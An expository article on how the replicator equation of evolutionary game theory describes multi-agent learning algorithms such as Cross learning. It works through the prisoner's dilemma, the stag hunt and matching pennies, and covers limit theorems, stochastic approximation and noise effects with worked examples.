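# Correspondences between evolutionary dynamics and multi-agent learning algorithms

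## Games, learners and the replicator equation

Evolutionary dynamics are equations for how a population's make-up changes under selection. Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies several agents, usually computer programs, that learn by trial and error while interacting, so that what works for one agent depends on what the others have learned. The two subjects share much of their mathematics. When agents play the same game repeatedly and adjust their behaviour in small steps, equations that biologists use for natural selection often describe their average behaviour. The central one is the replicator equation, in which each type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff.

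The replicator equation comes from biology. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith applied game theory, until then a theory of rational decision makers, to fights between animals. Taylor and Jonker expressed his ideas as a differential equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund later named it, as Sandholm recounts in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007). Economists then used it to model human behaviour, although births and deaths don't explain well why a habit spreads. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed that a simple learning rule, a form of what is now called Cross learning, follows the same equation when its steps become very small. They presented this result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

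Classical game theory assumes players who know the whole game and reason perfectly, and its main concept, the equilibrium, is static. Software agents rarely know the whole game, and they change as they learn, so Tuyls and Parsons (2007) argued in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* that evolutionary game theory fits them better. An equation for how a learning algorithm behaves also helps developers see where the algorithm tends to go, compare it with other algorithms and tune its parameters. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) surveys these uses.

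### Games, policies and equilibria

In a game in payoff-matrix form, the players choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. For two players, matrix A contains the row player's payoffs and matrix B contains the column player's. The entry aᵢⱼ is the row player's payoff when it plays action i and the column player plays action j.

*Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Tuyls and Nowé, 2005) divides two-player, two-action games into three classes. In the first, at least one player has an action that is always better. In the second, there are two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. In the third, the only equilibrium is mixed. One game from each class, with payoffs from Bloembergen and colleagues, is enough to show the main kinds of behaviour. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

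| Game (first action, second action) | Both play the first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both play the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. The row agent's policy is x and the column agent's is y. Action i has the expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ, the sum of aᵢⱼyⱼ over the opponent's actions j, and x has the expected payoff x·Ay, which weights each action's expected payoff by its probability. If the column agent in the stag hunt hunts stag with probability 0.8, the row agent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 for stag and 3 for hare, so mixing the two evenly gives it an expected payoff of 3.2.

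A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would do better if both cooperated. The stag hunt has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, hunting stag earns 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3, the same as hunting hare, so neither agent gains by changing its policy. In matching pennies, the row agent wins if the coins match and the column agent wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

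In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price introduced a stricter concept for populations, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group of agents playing any other strategy cannot invade. The definition applies to symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and it makes no difference which one is the row player. Let f(x, y) be the expected payoff of strategy x against strategy y. Then x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, either f(x, x) > f(y, x), or f(x, x) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) > f(y, y). In words, newcomers must do worse against incumbents than incumbents do against each other or, if they do equally well, must do worse against each other than incumbents do against them.

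Defection passes the test because if a share ε of the population cooperates, defectors earn 5ε + (1 − ε) and cooperators earn only 3ε, which is less for any ε. In the stag hunt, both pure equilibria pass. A population of stag hunters resists hare hunters as long as these make up less than a third of it, and a population of hare hunters resists stag hunters as long as these make up less than two thirds. The mixed equilibrium fails because a newcomer that always hunts stag earns 3 against the incumbents, the same as they earn against each other, but does better than they do against other newcomers. It earns 4 in those encounters, while an incumbent earns 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 3.67.

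### The replicator equation for one population and for two

Consider a very large population in which every individual has one fixed action and meets others at random. If xᵢ is the share of type i, the replicator equation, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) state it in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

The term in brackets is the payoff of type i minus the population average. Because it is multiplied by xᵢ, it is a growth rate per head, and a type with share zero stays at zero.

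For example, if half of a population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, defectors earn 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the average is 2.25. Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators changes at the rate 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375. After a time of 0.1, it has fallen by about 0.0375, to 0.4625. A second step gives a rate of about −0.364 and a share of about 0.426. With two types, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first type − payoff of the second), where x is the share of the first type. This gives the same initial rate of −0.375.

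A rest point is a state at which the dynamics do not move. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but some rest points are not equilibria, such as a population made up entirely of cooperators, which does not move because it has no defectors to multiply. Hofbauer and Sigmund present what game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. If a rest point is stable, meaning that paths starting near it stay near it, it is a Nash equilibrium. If an equilibrium is strict, meaning that any agent that changes its policy alone gets a lower payoff, nearby paths also converge to it. Nearby paths converge to an evolutionarily stable strategy too. These results do not guarantee that the dynamics reach an equilibrium from an arbitrary starting point.

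When the two players have different roles, each role needs a population of its own, and individuals meet only members of the other population. The equations become

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(xᵀB)ⱼ − x·By],

where (xᵀB)ⱼ is the column player's expected payoff from action j. The growth of a type now depends on the composition of the other population. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the usual idea of evolutionary stability makes little sense here, since invaders in one population never meet their own kind. A simpler criterion takes its place: a rest point of the two-population equation attracts all nearby paths if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. No mixed equilibrium is strict, so none can attract in this way.

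### Reading one agent's policy as a population

Bloembergen and colleagues match the vocabularies of the three fields term by term; the row on probabilities and shares follows from the others.

| Evolutionary game theory | Game theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Player | Agent |
| Type | Action | Action |
| Share of a type | Probability of an action | Probability of an action |
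| Distribution over types | Strategy | Policy |
| Fitness | Payoff | Reward |
| Game | Game | Environment |

In the first entry, a single agent corresponds to a whole population, and its actions correspond to the individuals. Börgers and Sarin described this as a "population of ideas" in the decision maker's mind, and *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016) turns this into an explicit model. For example, an agent might have a bag of 100 slips, 60 marked "stag" and 40 marked "hare". Each round it draws a slip at random, plays that action and puts the slip back, so the contents of the bag are its policy. The agent learns by replacing slips. In the model, two slips from one agent's bag each play against the same slip from the other agent's bag, and the higher-scoring of the two is more likely to replace the other. Slips in the same bag never play each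 other, so two learners need the two-population equation even if the game is symmetric.

In a population of 100 agents of which 60 always hunt stag, the share is again 0.6, but no agent randomises, and the share can change without any agent learning. According to Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, organisms inherit fixed strategies, fitness counts their offspring, and shares change through reproduction, whereas a learner adjusts its own mixed strategy according to how it values the outcomes. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the biological and learning models have an equation in common but no causal mechanism. This seems right, and it matters in practice. If payoffs are numbers of offspring, growth in proportion to payoff needs no further argument, but for a learner it depends on the update rule, and other equally plausible rules give other equations.

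The choice between one population and two can also reverse a prediction. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource. In the version that Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two hawks get −1 each, a hawk gets 2 against a dove, the dove gets 0, and two doves get 1 each. If a share p of its opponents are hawks, a hawk earns 1 − 2p more than a dove. In one population, the share of hawks settles at one half, which is evolutionarily stable. Suppose instead that two separate learners play the game, the first starting with a 0.6 probability of hawk and the second with 0.4. The first learner's opponent plays dove with probability 0.6, so the first learner's probability of hawk rises at the rate 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. The second learner's falls at the same rate, and they end as one pure hawk and one pure dove. The one-population equation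 describes two learners in a symmetric game only while their policies are identical, as in self-play, where an agent trains against itself or copies of itself.

### What the equation does in the three games

Let x and y now stand for the two agents' probabilities of playing the first action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the row agent's probability of cooperating changes at the rate −x(1 − x)(1 + y), which is negative whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1. The same holds for the other agent with x and y exchanged. If both agents sometimes defect at the start, they converge to mutual defection. An agent's cooperation declines faster when its partner is more likely to cooperate, because defecting then gains more.

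In the stag hunt the equations are dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 2). Each agent moves towards stag when the other hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, and towards hare otherwise. Both pure equilibria attract, so the starting point decides the outcome, and the set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is its basin of attraction. Here the border between the basins has an exact form, the curve x² + xy + y² = x + y, which runs from one corner of the square of starting points to the opposite one through the mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 2/3). (Along any path the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant, and the curve collects the paths that end at the mixed equilibrium.)

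Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, the row agent at first hunts stag more often, at the rate 0.1, while the column agent hunts it less, at the rate 0.08. The point is just on the hare side of the border, since 1.29 is less than 1.30, and both agents end up hunting hare. If y started at 0.9 instead, both would end up hunting stag. Tuyls and Parsons describe using basin size to measure how likely an outcome is when every starting point is equally likely. By that measure, the better equilibrium is less likely because its basin covers only about 26 percent of the square.

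In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics never settle. If x and y are the row and column agents' probabilities of playing heads, the equations are dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x), and the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every path. Starting from x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, where the product is 0.0525, the column agent shifts towards tails to exploit the surplus of heads. The row agent follows, the column agent turns back towards heads, and the pair eventually returns to its starting point after circling the equilibrium. Bloembergen and colleagues call this game zero-sum, though its payoffs add up to 1. Tuyls and Nowé use the version in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Both versions have the same orbits, because adding a constant to all payoffs leaves the equations unchanged and doubling the payoffs only doubles the speed.

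This cycling is easy to miss. On the orbit just described, the row agent's expected payoff stays between 0.46 and 0.54, and random variation in the rewards could easily hide changes that small. The cycling is even harder to see in rock-paper-scissors, where the average payoff is exactly zero at every point of the orbit. Garrido-Merchán followed the one-population equation for that game through 50,000 small numerical steps and found the policy still cycling. A chart of reward against training time would be flat, and a developer used to single agents would think the run had converged.

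### Identity, limit theorem and analogy

Claims that learning "is" evolution vary in strength. Garrido-Merchán grades the correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning as definitional identities, exact results that rest on a theorem, or structural analogies. The same grading works for learning and evolution, where the theorems concern mathematical limits.

Most entries in the dictionary above pair two names for the same mathematical object. A policy and a population state are the same list of numbers that add up to 1, and the expected reward of an action is the same sum as the fitness of a type. These matches hold by definition and need no proof, but they describe only the state at one moment, not how it changes.

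Börgers and Sarin's result about change over time is a limit theorem. It holds over any fixed, finite period as the step size (how far one experience moves a policy) goes to zero, with time rescaled to match. An actual learner has a positive step size and may run for much longer. The closed orbits of matching pennies are therefore a sound prediction for a slow learner over a limited period, but the theorem does not establish where that learner will be after unlimited play.

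The correspondence between forgetting and mutation is weaker still, because it is only an analogy. Learners that forget old experience drift towards choosing at random, and in the differential equation this drift looks much like mutation. But Nicole and colleagues built a finite population of ideas whose large-population limit is that equation, and found that an idea could still die out for good. Mutation would prevent this by reintroducing the idea.

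## Deriving the replicator equation from Cross learning

To derive a differential equation from a learning algorithm, one first writes down how a single round changes the policy, then averages that change over all possible outcomes of the round. Finally, one lets the step size and the time assigned to each round shrink to zero in proportion. The resulting equation gives the algorithm's mean dynamics. Cross learning is the easiest case because the agent stores only its policy.

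### Cross's rule

Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, applied stochastic learning theory, which Bush and Mosteller had developed in psychology in the 1950s, to the behaviour of firms. In the rule that now bears Cross's name, an agent that plays action j and receives reward r changes its probabilities as follows:

xⱼ ← xⱼ + αr(1 − xⱼ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ − αr xᵢ for every other action i.

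Here α is the step size, which is 1 in the basic rule, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and an agent plays an action that has probability 0.6 and receives a reward of 0.5. The probability of that action rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, to 0.62. If there is only one other action, its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.38.

Any positive reward raises the probability of the action that earned it, even if another action would have earned more. A poor action loses probability over time only because better actions gain more when the agent plays them.

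Engineers arrived at nearly the same rule through learning automata, simple devices that adjust action probabilities according to the response they get. The linear reward-inaction automaton makes an action more likely after a favourable response and leaves its probabilities unchanged after an unfavourable one. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) notes that the usual form accepts only the responses 0 and 1. If the automaton also accepts the values in between, with a step size of 1 it is identical to Cross learning, an equivalence that Bloembergen and colleagues point out. Even the 0-or-1 automaton has the same expected change as Cross learning if, for example, a reward of 0.6 becomes a favourable response with probability 0.6, although its individual steps vary more.

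### From one update to the replicator equation

Let Rᵢ be the expected reward of action i against the opponent's current policy. With probability xᵢ the agent plays i, and xᵢ then rises by αRᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it plays some other action j, and xᵢ then falls by αRⱼxᵢ on average. Adding up the cases gives

expected change in xᵢ = xᵢ αRᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σ xⱼ αRⱼ xᵢ, with the sum over all j other than i.

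Every term contains αxᵢ, so it can go in front:

expected change in xᵢ = αxᵢ [Rᵢ − xᵢRᵢ − Σ xⱼRⱼ], with the same sum.

The term xᵢRᵢ is exactly the one missing from the sum. Once it is included, the sum runs over all actions and equals the agent's average reward:

expected change in xᵢ = αxᵢ [Rᵢ − Σ xⱼRⱼ], with the sum over all j.

In a two-player game, Rᵢ is (Ay)ᵢ and the average reward is x·Ay, so the expected change in xᵢ is α times the right-hand side of the two-population replicator equation. The agent never calculates its average reward. The average appears because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so increasing one reduces the total of the others.

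The prisoner's dilemma is a useful check. Dividing its payoffs by 5 brings them into the range from 0 to 1. If both agents cooperate with probability one half, the four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcome | Row agent's reward | Change in its probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | +0.3α |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0 | 0 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 1 | −0.5α |
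| Both defect | 0.2 | −0.1α |

The average of the last column is −0.075α. The formula gives the same result. Cooperating has an expected reward of 0.3 and defecting has 0.6, so the average is 0.45, and 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075. With the original payoffs, the replicator equation gave a rate of −0.375, which is five times as fast. Both agents cooperate more after a round of mutual cooperation, but the other outcomes together reduce cooperation by a larger amount.

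### What Börgers and Sarin proved

An actual learner moves by random jumps, so the expected change does not yet give a differential equation. In the example, the random part of one step has a standard deviation of about 0.29α, nearly four times the expected change. Over n rounds, however, the expected changes add up roughly in proportion to n, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only in proportion to the square root of n. Many small steps therefore follow the average more closely than a few large ones.

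Suppose each round takes α units of time, so a period T contains T/α rounds. Börgers and Sarin proved that as α goes to zero, the policies of Cross learners converge to the solution of the replicator equation with the same starting point. In Garrido-Merchán's statement of the theorem, T can be any fixed, finite period.

Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, proved a similar result for Cross learning with a small added pull towards a fixed policy. Their proof uses a theorem by Norman about learning in small steps, which also bounds the errors. The average policy over many runs differs from the solution of the differential equation by an amount of order α, and the variance between runs is also of order α. The standard deviation between runs therefore shrinks with the square root of α, so halving it requires steps a quarter as large and four times as many rounds.

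In the prisoner's dilemma above, the replicator equation predicts that cooperation falls from 0.5 to about 0.427 by time 1. With a step size of 0.001, reaching time 1 takes 1,000 rounds, and the standard deviation across runs is just under 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, it takes ten rounds, and the standard deviation is just under 0.1. That is larger than the predicted fall, so a single run with this step size is weak evidence about whether the equation is right. Bloembergen and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 to simulate pairs of Cross learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies, and the learners' paths followed the replicator dynamics closely.

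### Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1

Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 keeps the policy valid. As long as αr is in this range, the new probability of the action played is a weighted average of its old probability and 1, so it stays between 0 and 1. With the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a step size of 1, an agent that defects against a cooperator would raise its probability of defecting from 0.5 to 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.

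The range is stricter than necessary. Bauer and colleagues note that rewards need only be bounded and nonnegative, provided the step size α is small enough. For Cross learning, α times the largest reward must not exceed 1, so a step size of 0.1 would be safe with the original payoffs.

Negative rewards are harder to handle because they can push a probability below zero. In the version of matching pennies where the loser gets −1, suppose an agent whose probability of heads is 0.05 plays heads and loses. With a step size of 0.1, the new probability is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.045. A smaller step size doesn't prevent this, but it happens only at smaller probabilities. If the program replaces negative probabilities with zero, no error appears, but the agent never plays heads again because Cross's rule cannot raise a probability from zero. If an action disappears early in a run, it is worth checking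 for negative rewards.

Adding a large enough constant to all rewards removes the negative ones without changing the replicator equation, but it adds noise. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 1 whatever it does, the expected change in its policy is zero. With a step size of 0.1 and two equally likely actions, a single round still raises the probability of the chosen action by 0.05. It is therefore best to add the smallest constant that removes the negative rewards.

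Dividing the two agents' rewards by different numbers changes how fast one agent learns relative to the other. In the stag hunt, agents that start with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 of hunting stag end up hunting hare, by a narrow margin. If the second agent's rewards are halved, it abandons stag more slowly, so the first agent's probability of stag passes two thirds before the second's falls below it, and both end up hunting stag. Halving the second agent's step size would have the same effect. Developers who normalise each agent's rewards separately can therefore change the outcome without meaning to.

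### When low rewards deter

When an action's reward is too low, the agent can also reduce that action's probability by an amount proportional to that probability, instead of putting a negative number into Cross's formula. The policy then stays valid if the steps are small enough, but the mean dynamics change.

In the working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which their learning model follows the replicator equation. When those conditions fail, the replicator process still plays an important part, but there is also an effect they call probability matching, which means choosing an action as often as it is the best choice. Psychologists and experimental economists have repeatedly reported this effect, according to *Probability matching and reinforcement learning*.

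A model with an aspiration level shows how the effect can arise. In the model of Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, a reward above the aspiration level reinforces an action and a reward below it deters the agent from that action. Suppose there are two actions, the aspiration level is fixed, and the strength of each effect is proportional to the distance between reward and aspiration. Averaging as before, the probability x of the first action has the expected change

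α [x(1 − x)(R₁ − R₂) + (1 − 2x)D],

where D is the average amount by which rewards fall short of the aspiration level. The first term is the replicator equation. The second pushes the policy towards an even mixture, and it disappears if no reward ever falls short. Cross learning is the case in which the aspiration level is zero.

For example, suppose that in each round exactly one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and that the first action is the rewarded one in 70 percent of rounds. A Cross learner's expected change is 0.4αx(1 − x), which is always towards the first action. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the two terms add up to 0.5α(0.7 − x), so the agent settles near playing the first action 70 percent of the time. Its reward then averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per round, compared with 0.7 for always playing the first action. In a training run, the policy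 stays near a mixture even though the environment is fixed and one action is clearly better.

Letting the aspiration level adapt does not remove the problem. In the 2000 model, it moves towards the payoffs the agent receives. Börgers and Sarin found that this can improve long-run performance by keeping the agent from being dissatisfied with even its best action, but that it also causes probability matching and lasting departures from the highest expected payoff. A plausible reason is that when rewards vary, an aspiration level close to their average is above some of them.

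### One learner and a population of learners

So far each player has been a single Cross learner, whose policy corresponds to a population of actions. In a large population of Cross learners, each member has its own policy. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) showed that the distribution of these policies follows the replicator continuity equation. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which all agents start with the same policy.

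Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, write the equation out for two actions. Let p(x, t) be the density of agents that play the first action with probability x at time t. Each agent's x moves at the replicator rate x(1 − x)(R₁ − R₂), where the rewards now depend on what the whole population does, and so

∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p · x(1 − x)(R₁ − R₂)].

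As in an equation for traffic on a road, the density at a point changes by the difference between the number of agents arriving and the number leaving. The derivation assumes infinitely many agents that all use the same algorithm with the same parameters. In simulations with 1,000 agents, averaged over 100 runs, Hu and colleagues found that the equation predicted the average behaviour well. They caution against applying it to populations that are structured or mix different kinds of learner. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) uses an equation of the same type for agents that learn from regret, the extra payoff they would have received by always playing the best single action in hindsight.

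If m is the mean of x across the population and v is its variance, the mean changes at the rate (R₁ − R₂)[m(1 − m) − v]. For a given mean, a higher variance therefore makes the change slower. In the public goods game that Hu and colleagues use, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating. If every agent defects with probability 0.5, average defection rises at the rate 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If half the agents defect with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, the average is the same but the rate is only 0.045. If half always defect and half always cooperate, nothing changes, whatever the rewards, because Cross learners with pure policies have stopped learning. Natural selection would still change this population, since defectors would leave more offspring.

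With two actions, variety among the policies changes only how fast the mean policy moves, because the mean always moves towards the action that currently earns more. However, Lahkar and Seymour found that in coordination games with three actions, the variance of the initial policies also affects which equilibrium the population reaches. The average initial policy is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of such a game.

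Lahkar and Seymour also give an example of a two-action game in which the mean converges to a mixed equilibrium while the agents' policies remain different. The same can happen in the hawk-dove game. Suppose half of a population starts with a 0.2 probability of playing hawk and half with 0.6. Hawks earn more than doves until the average probability reaches one half. By then, the dynamics have multiplied every agent's odds of playing hawk by the same factor, about 1.63. The two groups settle at probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.71, so the population average is at the equilibrium of one half although no agent plays hawk with that probability.

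## Checking that the differential equation describes the algorithm

The theorem of Börgers and Sarin covers one learning rule over a fixed period. Stochastic approximation is the general theory that links a noisy step-by-step algorithm to its mean dynamics, and it also deals with learning that never stops. It begins by writing each update as

new policy = old policy + α × (expected motion + noise).

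Here α is again the step size. The expected motion depends only on the current policies and gives the mean dynamics. The noise is what remains after subtracting the expected motion, so it averages zero.

As with Cross learning, the expected motion grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 1/α updates, where α is the step size, the expected motion can move a policy by about 1 and the noise can move it by about √α. With a step size of 0.001, a policy can therefore cross much of its range in a thousand updates, while noise displaces it by about 0.03. After 1/α² updates, here a million, noise alone can move the policy by about 1 if nothing pulls it back, so a differential equation that is accurate over a thousand updates can be useless over a million.

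### Constant steps over a fixed period

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, studied populations of N individuals in which one individual at a time may switch strategy. Each switch changes a strategy's population share by 1/N, which acts as the step size. Over any fixed period, the probability that some share differs from the differential equation's solution by more than ε at any time is at most C exp(−cε²N), where C and c are constants. Doubling the population squares the exponential factor, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. Halving ε requires four times the population to keep the factor the same.

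The result extends beyond a fixed period if the solution enters the basin of an attractor, which is a rest point or larger set that all nearby paths approach. The population then very probably follows the solution to the attractor and stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with N.

### Steps that shrink for ever

Many algorithms take smaller and smaller steps, typically of size 1/n in round n. These steps add up to infinity, so the policy can still travel any distance. But their squares have a finite sum, so all the noise after round n adds up to only about 1/√n. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) is the standard account. Over any fixed stretch of time late in a run, the learner stays close to the solution of the differential equation that starts from its current policy, and the gap shrinks to zero as the run continues. *A unified stochastic approximation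 framework for learning in games* (2022) establishes this for seven algorithms, provided that any bias in their payoff estimates vanishes and the noise doesn't grow too fast.

The policies are guaranteed to approach a kind of chain-recurrent set called "internally chain transitive", which need not be a rest point. Within such a set, one can get from any point to any other by following the equation for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps in between. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) gives the formal definition. In the stag hunt, every such set is a single rest point, so the policies converge to one of the four pure combinations or to the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, small jumps lead from each closed orbit to the next, so the whole square of policies qualifies and the theorem doesn't narrow down where the policies end up.

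The algorithm may also need a very large number of rounds to approach the limit. With a step size of 1/n in round n, a million rounds amount to only about 14 units of time, little more than one cycle near the equilibrium of matching pennies with rewards of 1 and 0. Completing one more cycle would bring the total to nearly 300,000 times as many rounds.

Three of the five rest points in the stag hunt are unstable. Noise normally pushes a process away from an unstable rest point, but it may not do so at a pure policy, because the noise fades as the other actions become rare. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) shows that several published proofs overlooked this problem, although their conclusions were right.

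Comparing two learning rules shows what determines whether the differential equation describes the algorithm. In the Erev-Roth model, an agent keeps a positive score for each action, plays actions with probabilities proportional to their scores, and adds each payoff to the score of the action that earned it. Arthur's variant also rescales the scores after every round so that their total is a constant C times the round number. Suppose one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, and an agent happens to play the worse one first.

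In the Erev-Roth model, the probability of the better action then falls roughly like 1/n. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to try the better action again. In Arthur's variant with C = 1/2, the probability falls like 1/n². If it starts at 1/2, it falls to 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and the agent has about a 30 percent chance of never trying the better action. The mean dynamics of both rules lead away from the worse action.

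Hopkins and Posch proved that Erev-Roth learners with positive payoffs and positive initial scores have zero probability of converging to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, they also have zero probability of converging to an equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator equation, meaning that small deviations from it grow exponentially. In the stag hunt, these learners therefore end up either both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

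### Constant steps for ever

With a constant step size, the noise never disappears. Benaïm and Weibull show that if individuals only imitate strategies already in use, and can abandon any strategy unless everyone in their population uses it, a finite population is certain to reach a pure combination and stay there. Near an attractor, this may take too long to matter in practice. It happens much sooner in matching pennies, which has no attractor inside the square.

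Take rewards of 0.75 for winning and 0.25 for losing, which halve the speed of the replicator equation in matching pennies but leave its orbits unchanged. With x and y again the probabilities of heads, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is constant on each orbit, is 1/16 at the equilibrium and 0 when either policy is pure. For two Cross learners, averaging over the four outcomes of a round gives an exact result: the expected product after the round is

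(1 − 0.75²α²)(1 − 0.25²α²)

times the product before it, whatever the current policies. It therefore shrinks towards zero, and the policies drift to the edge of the square.

| Step size | Rounds per cycle near the equilibrium | Rounds until the expected product halves | Cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 251 | 111 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 2,513 | 11,090 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 25,133 | 1,109,000 | 44 |

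The predicted cycle hardly has time to appear with the largest step size, but with the smallest it describes the first few hundred thousand rounds well.

Near a corner the learners can get stuck, because Cross's rule reinforces even a losing action if its reward is positive. Suppose both agents play heads with probability 0.99 and the step size is 0.1. As long as they keep playing heads, the row agent's probability of tails shrinks by 7.5 percent a round and the column agent's by 2.5 percent. The chance that neither ever plays tails is about 59 percent. If neither does, the column agent loses every round, even though tails would win. With a step size of 0.01, the chance from the same starting point is about 0.5 percent. But for any constant step size, the chance of getting stuck is above some fixed minimum from every pair of policies, so the learners eventually get stuck.

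With rewards of 1 and 0, the loser's policy doesn't change, so the learners can't stay at any corner permanently. They still drift to the edge, where they stay near one corner after another for longer and longer periods, so the last period in a finite run looks like convergence.

Erev-Roth learners, by contrast, converge to the mixed equilibrium in games of this kind, where the payoffs have a constant sum and the only equilibrium is mixed, according to a proof by Beggs that Hopkins and Posch cite. The mean dynamics of Erev-Roth learners are the replicator equation with a separate, changing speed for each agent, since an agent that has earned more takes smaller steps.

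### Noise in the payoffs

Noise can also come from errors in the payoffs themselves. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, studied learners that keep a running total of the payoff to every action, played or not, and turn the totals into a policy. One way to do this is softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total. Without noise, the softmax version follows the replicator equation. Cauvin and colleagues add random shocks to the totals at every moment and prove that in any game, at any noise level, every agent comes arbitrarily close to a pure policy in finite time.

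A softmax learner with two equally good actions shows why. The difference between the two actions' totals is a random walk, and nothing pulls it back to zero. If each total receives independent noise with variance 1 per unit of time, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 by time 100. In about three runs out of four, it is then more than 4.6 from zero, which gives one action a probability above 0.99.

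Unlike Cross learners, these agents can't settle on a losing action, because the totals of unplayed actions keep growing and eventually show that another action is better. Cauvin and colleagues prove that the policies can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. Matching pennies has none, so the policies never converge in that game. The average time they take to leave any region away from the edge is finite, but the average time to return is infinite.

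This depends on how the noise enters the model. Cauvin and colleagues contrast their model with an older one of noisy imitation. Both reduce to the same replicator equation when the noise is removed, but in the older model, enough noise makes every pure combination stable, whatever the game. Adding a noise term to the replicator equation without deriving it from the algorithm is therefore risky. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) also finds that in certain games with continuous actions, the mean dynamics partly counter the outward drift.

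An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it played can still estimate the payoffs of its other actions. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe the usual method in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*. The agent divides the observed payoff by the probability of the action it played, adds the result to that action's total, and adds nothing to the other totals. This keeps the mean dynamics correct but makes the estimates for rare actions very noisy. An action with probability 0.01 and payoff 0.5 gets an estimate of 50 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of about 5. The noise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cauvin and colleagues assume bounded noise, so their theorems do not directly apply.

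### Small steps or large batches

Another way to reduce noise is to hold the policies fixed for a batch of K rounds and then make one update from the average. This divides the variance of the noise in each update by K. As K grows, the algorithm approaches a deterministic rule that still moves in finite steps.

*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) compared Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with its deterministic prediction in a two-state version of matching pennies. Over 100 policy updates, the learners' paths followed the prediction more closely as the batch size rose from 50 to 500 to 5,000 rounds, but the largest batch size required 505,000 rounds of play. Replaying stored experiences cut this to 5,100 rounds. One form of replay still matched the prediction well in a problem with one agent, but not with two, because it ignored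 the other agent's actions.

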